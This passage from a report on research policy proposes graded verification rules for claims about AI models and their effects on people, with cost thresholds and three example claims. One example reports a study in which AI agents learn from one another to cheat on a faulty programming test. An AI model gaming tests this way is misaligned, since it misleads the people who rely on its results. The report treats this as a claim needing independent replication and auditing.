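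| Claim | Stays relevant for | Choose the many-team study if a wrong answer costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| About a model | 1 year | $4.8 million a year |
| About a model | 2 years | $530,000 a year |
| About people | 2 years | Never; one team is better at any stakes |
| About people | 5 years | $1.8 million a year |

In the third row, the claim about people will matter for only two years, so the harm from waiting eight more months outweighs the benefit of the extra accuracy, however high the stakes. With these numbers, 30 sites can be the better choice only if a claim about people will matter for more than two and a half years, or a claim about a model for more than ten and a half months. If the many-team study had only an 8% chance of correcting a wrong decision, the threshold for claims about people would rise to three and a half years. The probabilities are guesses, so funders should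 try several values.

The rule could then have four grades:

1. Every published claim comes with the exact model version, the prompts or materials, the raw data, the code, and a statement of what the team planned in advance and what it tried.
2. If others will rely on the claim, one team preregisters a confirmatory test, and an independent team repeats it with new materials.
3. If a developer has a stake in the result, an outside auditor checks the plan, logs and paper against one another. If experts disagree about what would count as a fair test, the two sides design it together.
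4. If the claim will outlast the study, a wrong answer would be costly, and a poll of researchers shows real doubt, whoever wants to act on the claim pays for a many-team test.

*Principles and Guidelines* warns against adopting its recommendations piecemeal, because they depend on one another. For example, preregistration offers little protection if researchers don't have to disclose all their outcomes. The lower grades therefore have to be complete in themselves, and each grade includes the requirements of the grades below it.

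### Three claims under the rule

Ezaki and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol, when asked to pick customer requests at random, favored those with low codes. The finding covers one model version, and the exact pattern may not hold for later versions. A company can also easily avoid the problem by using an ordinary random number generator. The second grade is therefore enough for this finding. The researchers have already confirmed the main pattern on new requests, but another team still needs to register a plan publicly and repeat the test with its own codes and instructions.

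Vaid's claim that AI agents learn to cheat from one another deserves more scrutiny. Companies that run large groups of agents could suffer serious losses if it is true, and could waste money on safeguards if it isn't. The exact cheating rates will soon be out of date, but the general claim could matter for years. It rests on one researcher's experiments with one kind of temptation, a faulty programming test, and one of the models never cheated. Once Vaid releases the protocols and data, an auditor should check them against the paper. If a poll then shows that researchers are divided, the claim should be tested in a many-designs study, in which teams devise different temptations and try them on the same models.

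The case for a trial at many sites is strongest for the claim that companion chatbots make people lonelier. Very large numbers of people could be affected, and the two studies described at the start of this report do not settle the question. The claim should also stay relevant longer than most, provided that the effect comes from how people use chatbots and not from one model's behavior. But a four-week trial would cost more than the $401,000 budgeted for single sessions, so researchers on both sides should first agree on a measure of loneliness, a control group without a chatbot, and the smallest effect worth worrying about. One team could then run a pilot to see whether enough people will accept being in the control group, before the organizers commit 30 sites.
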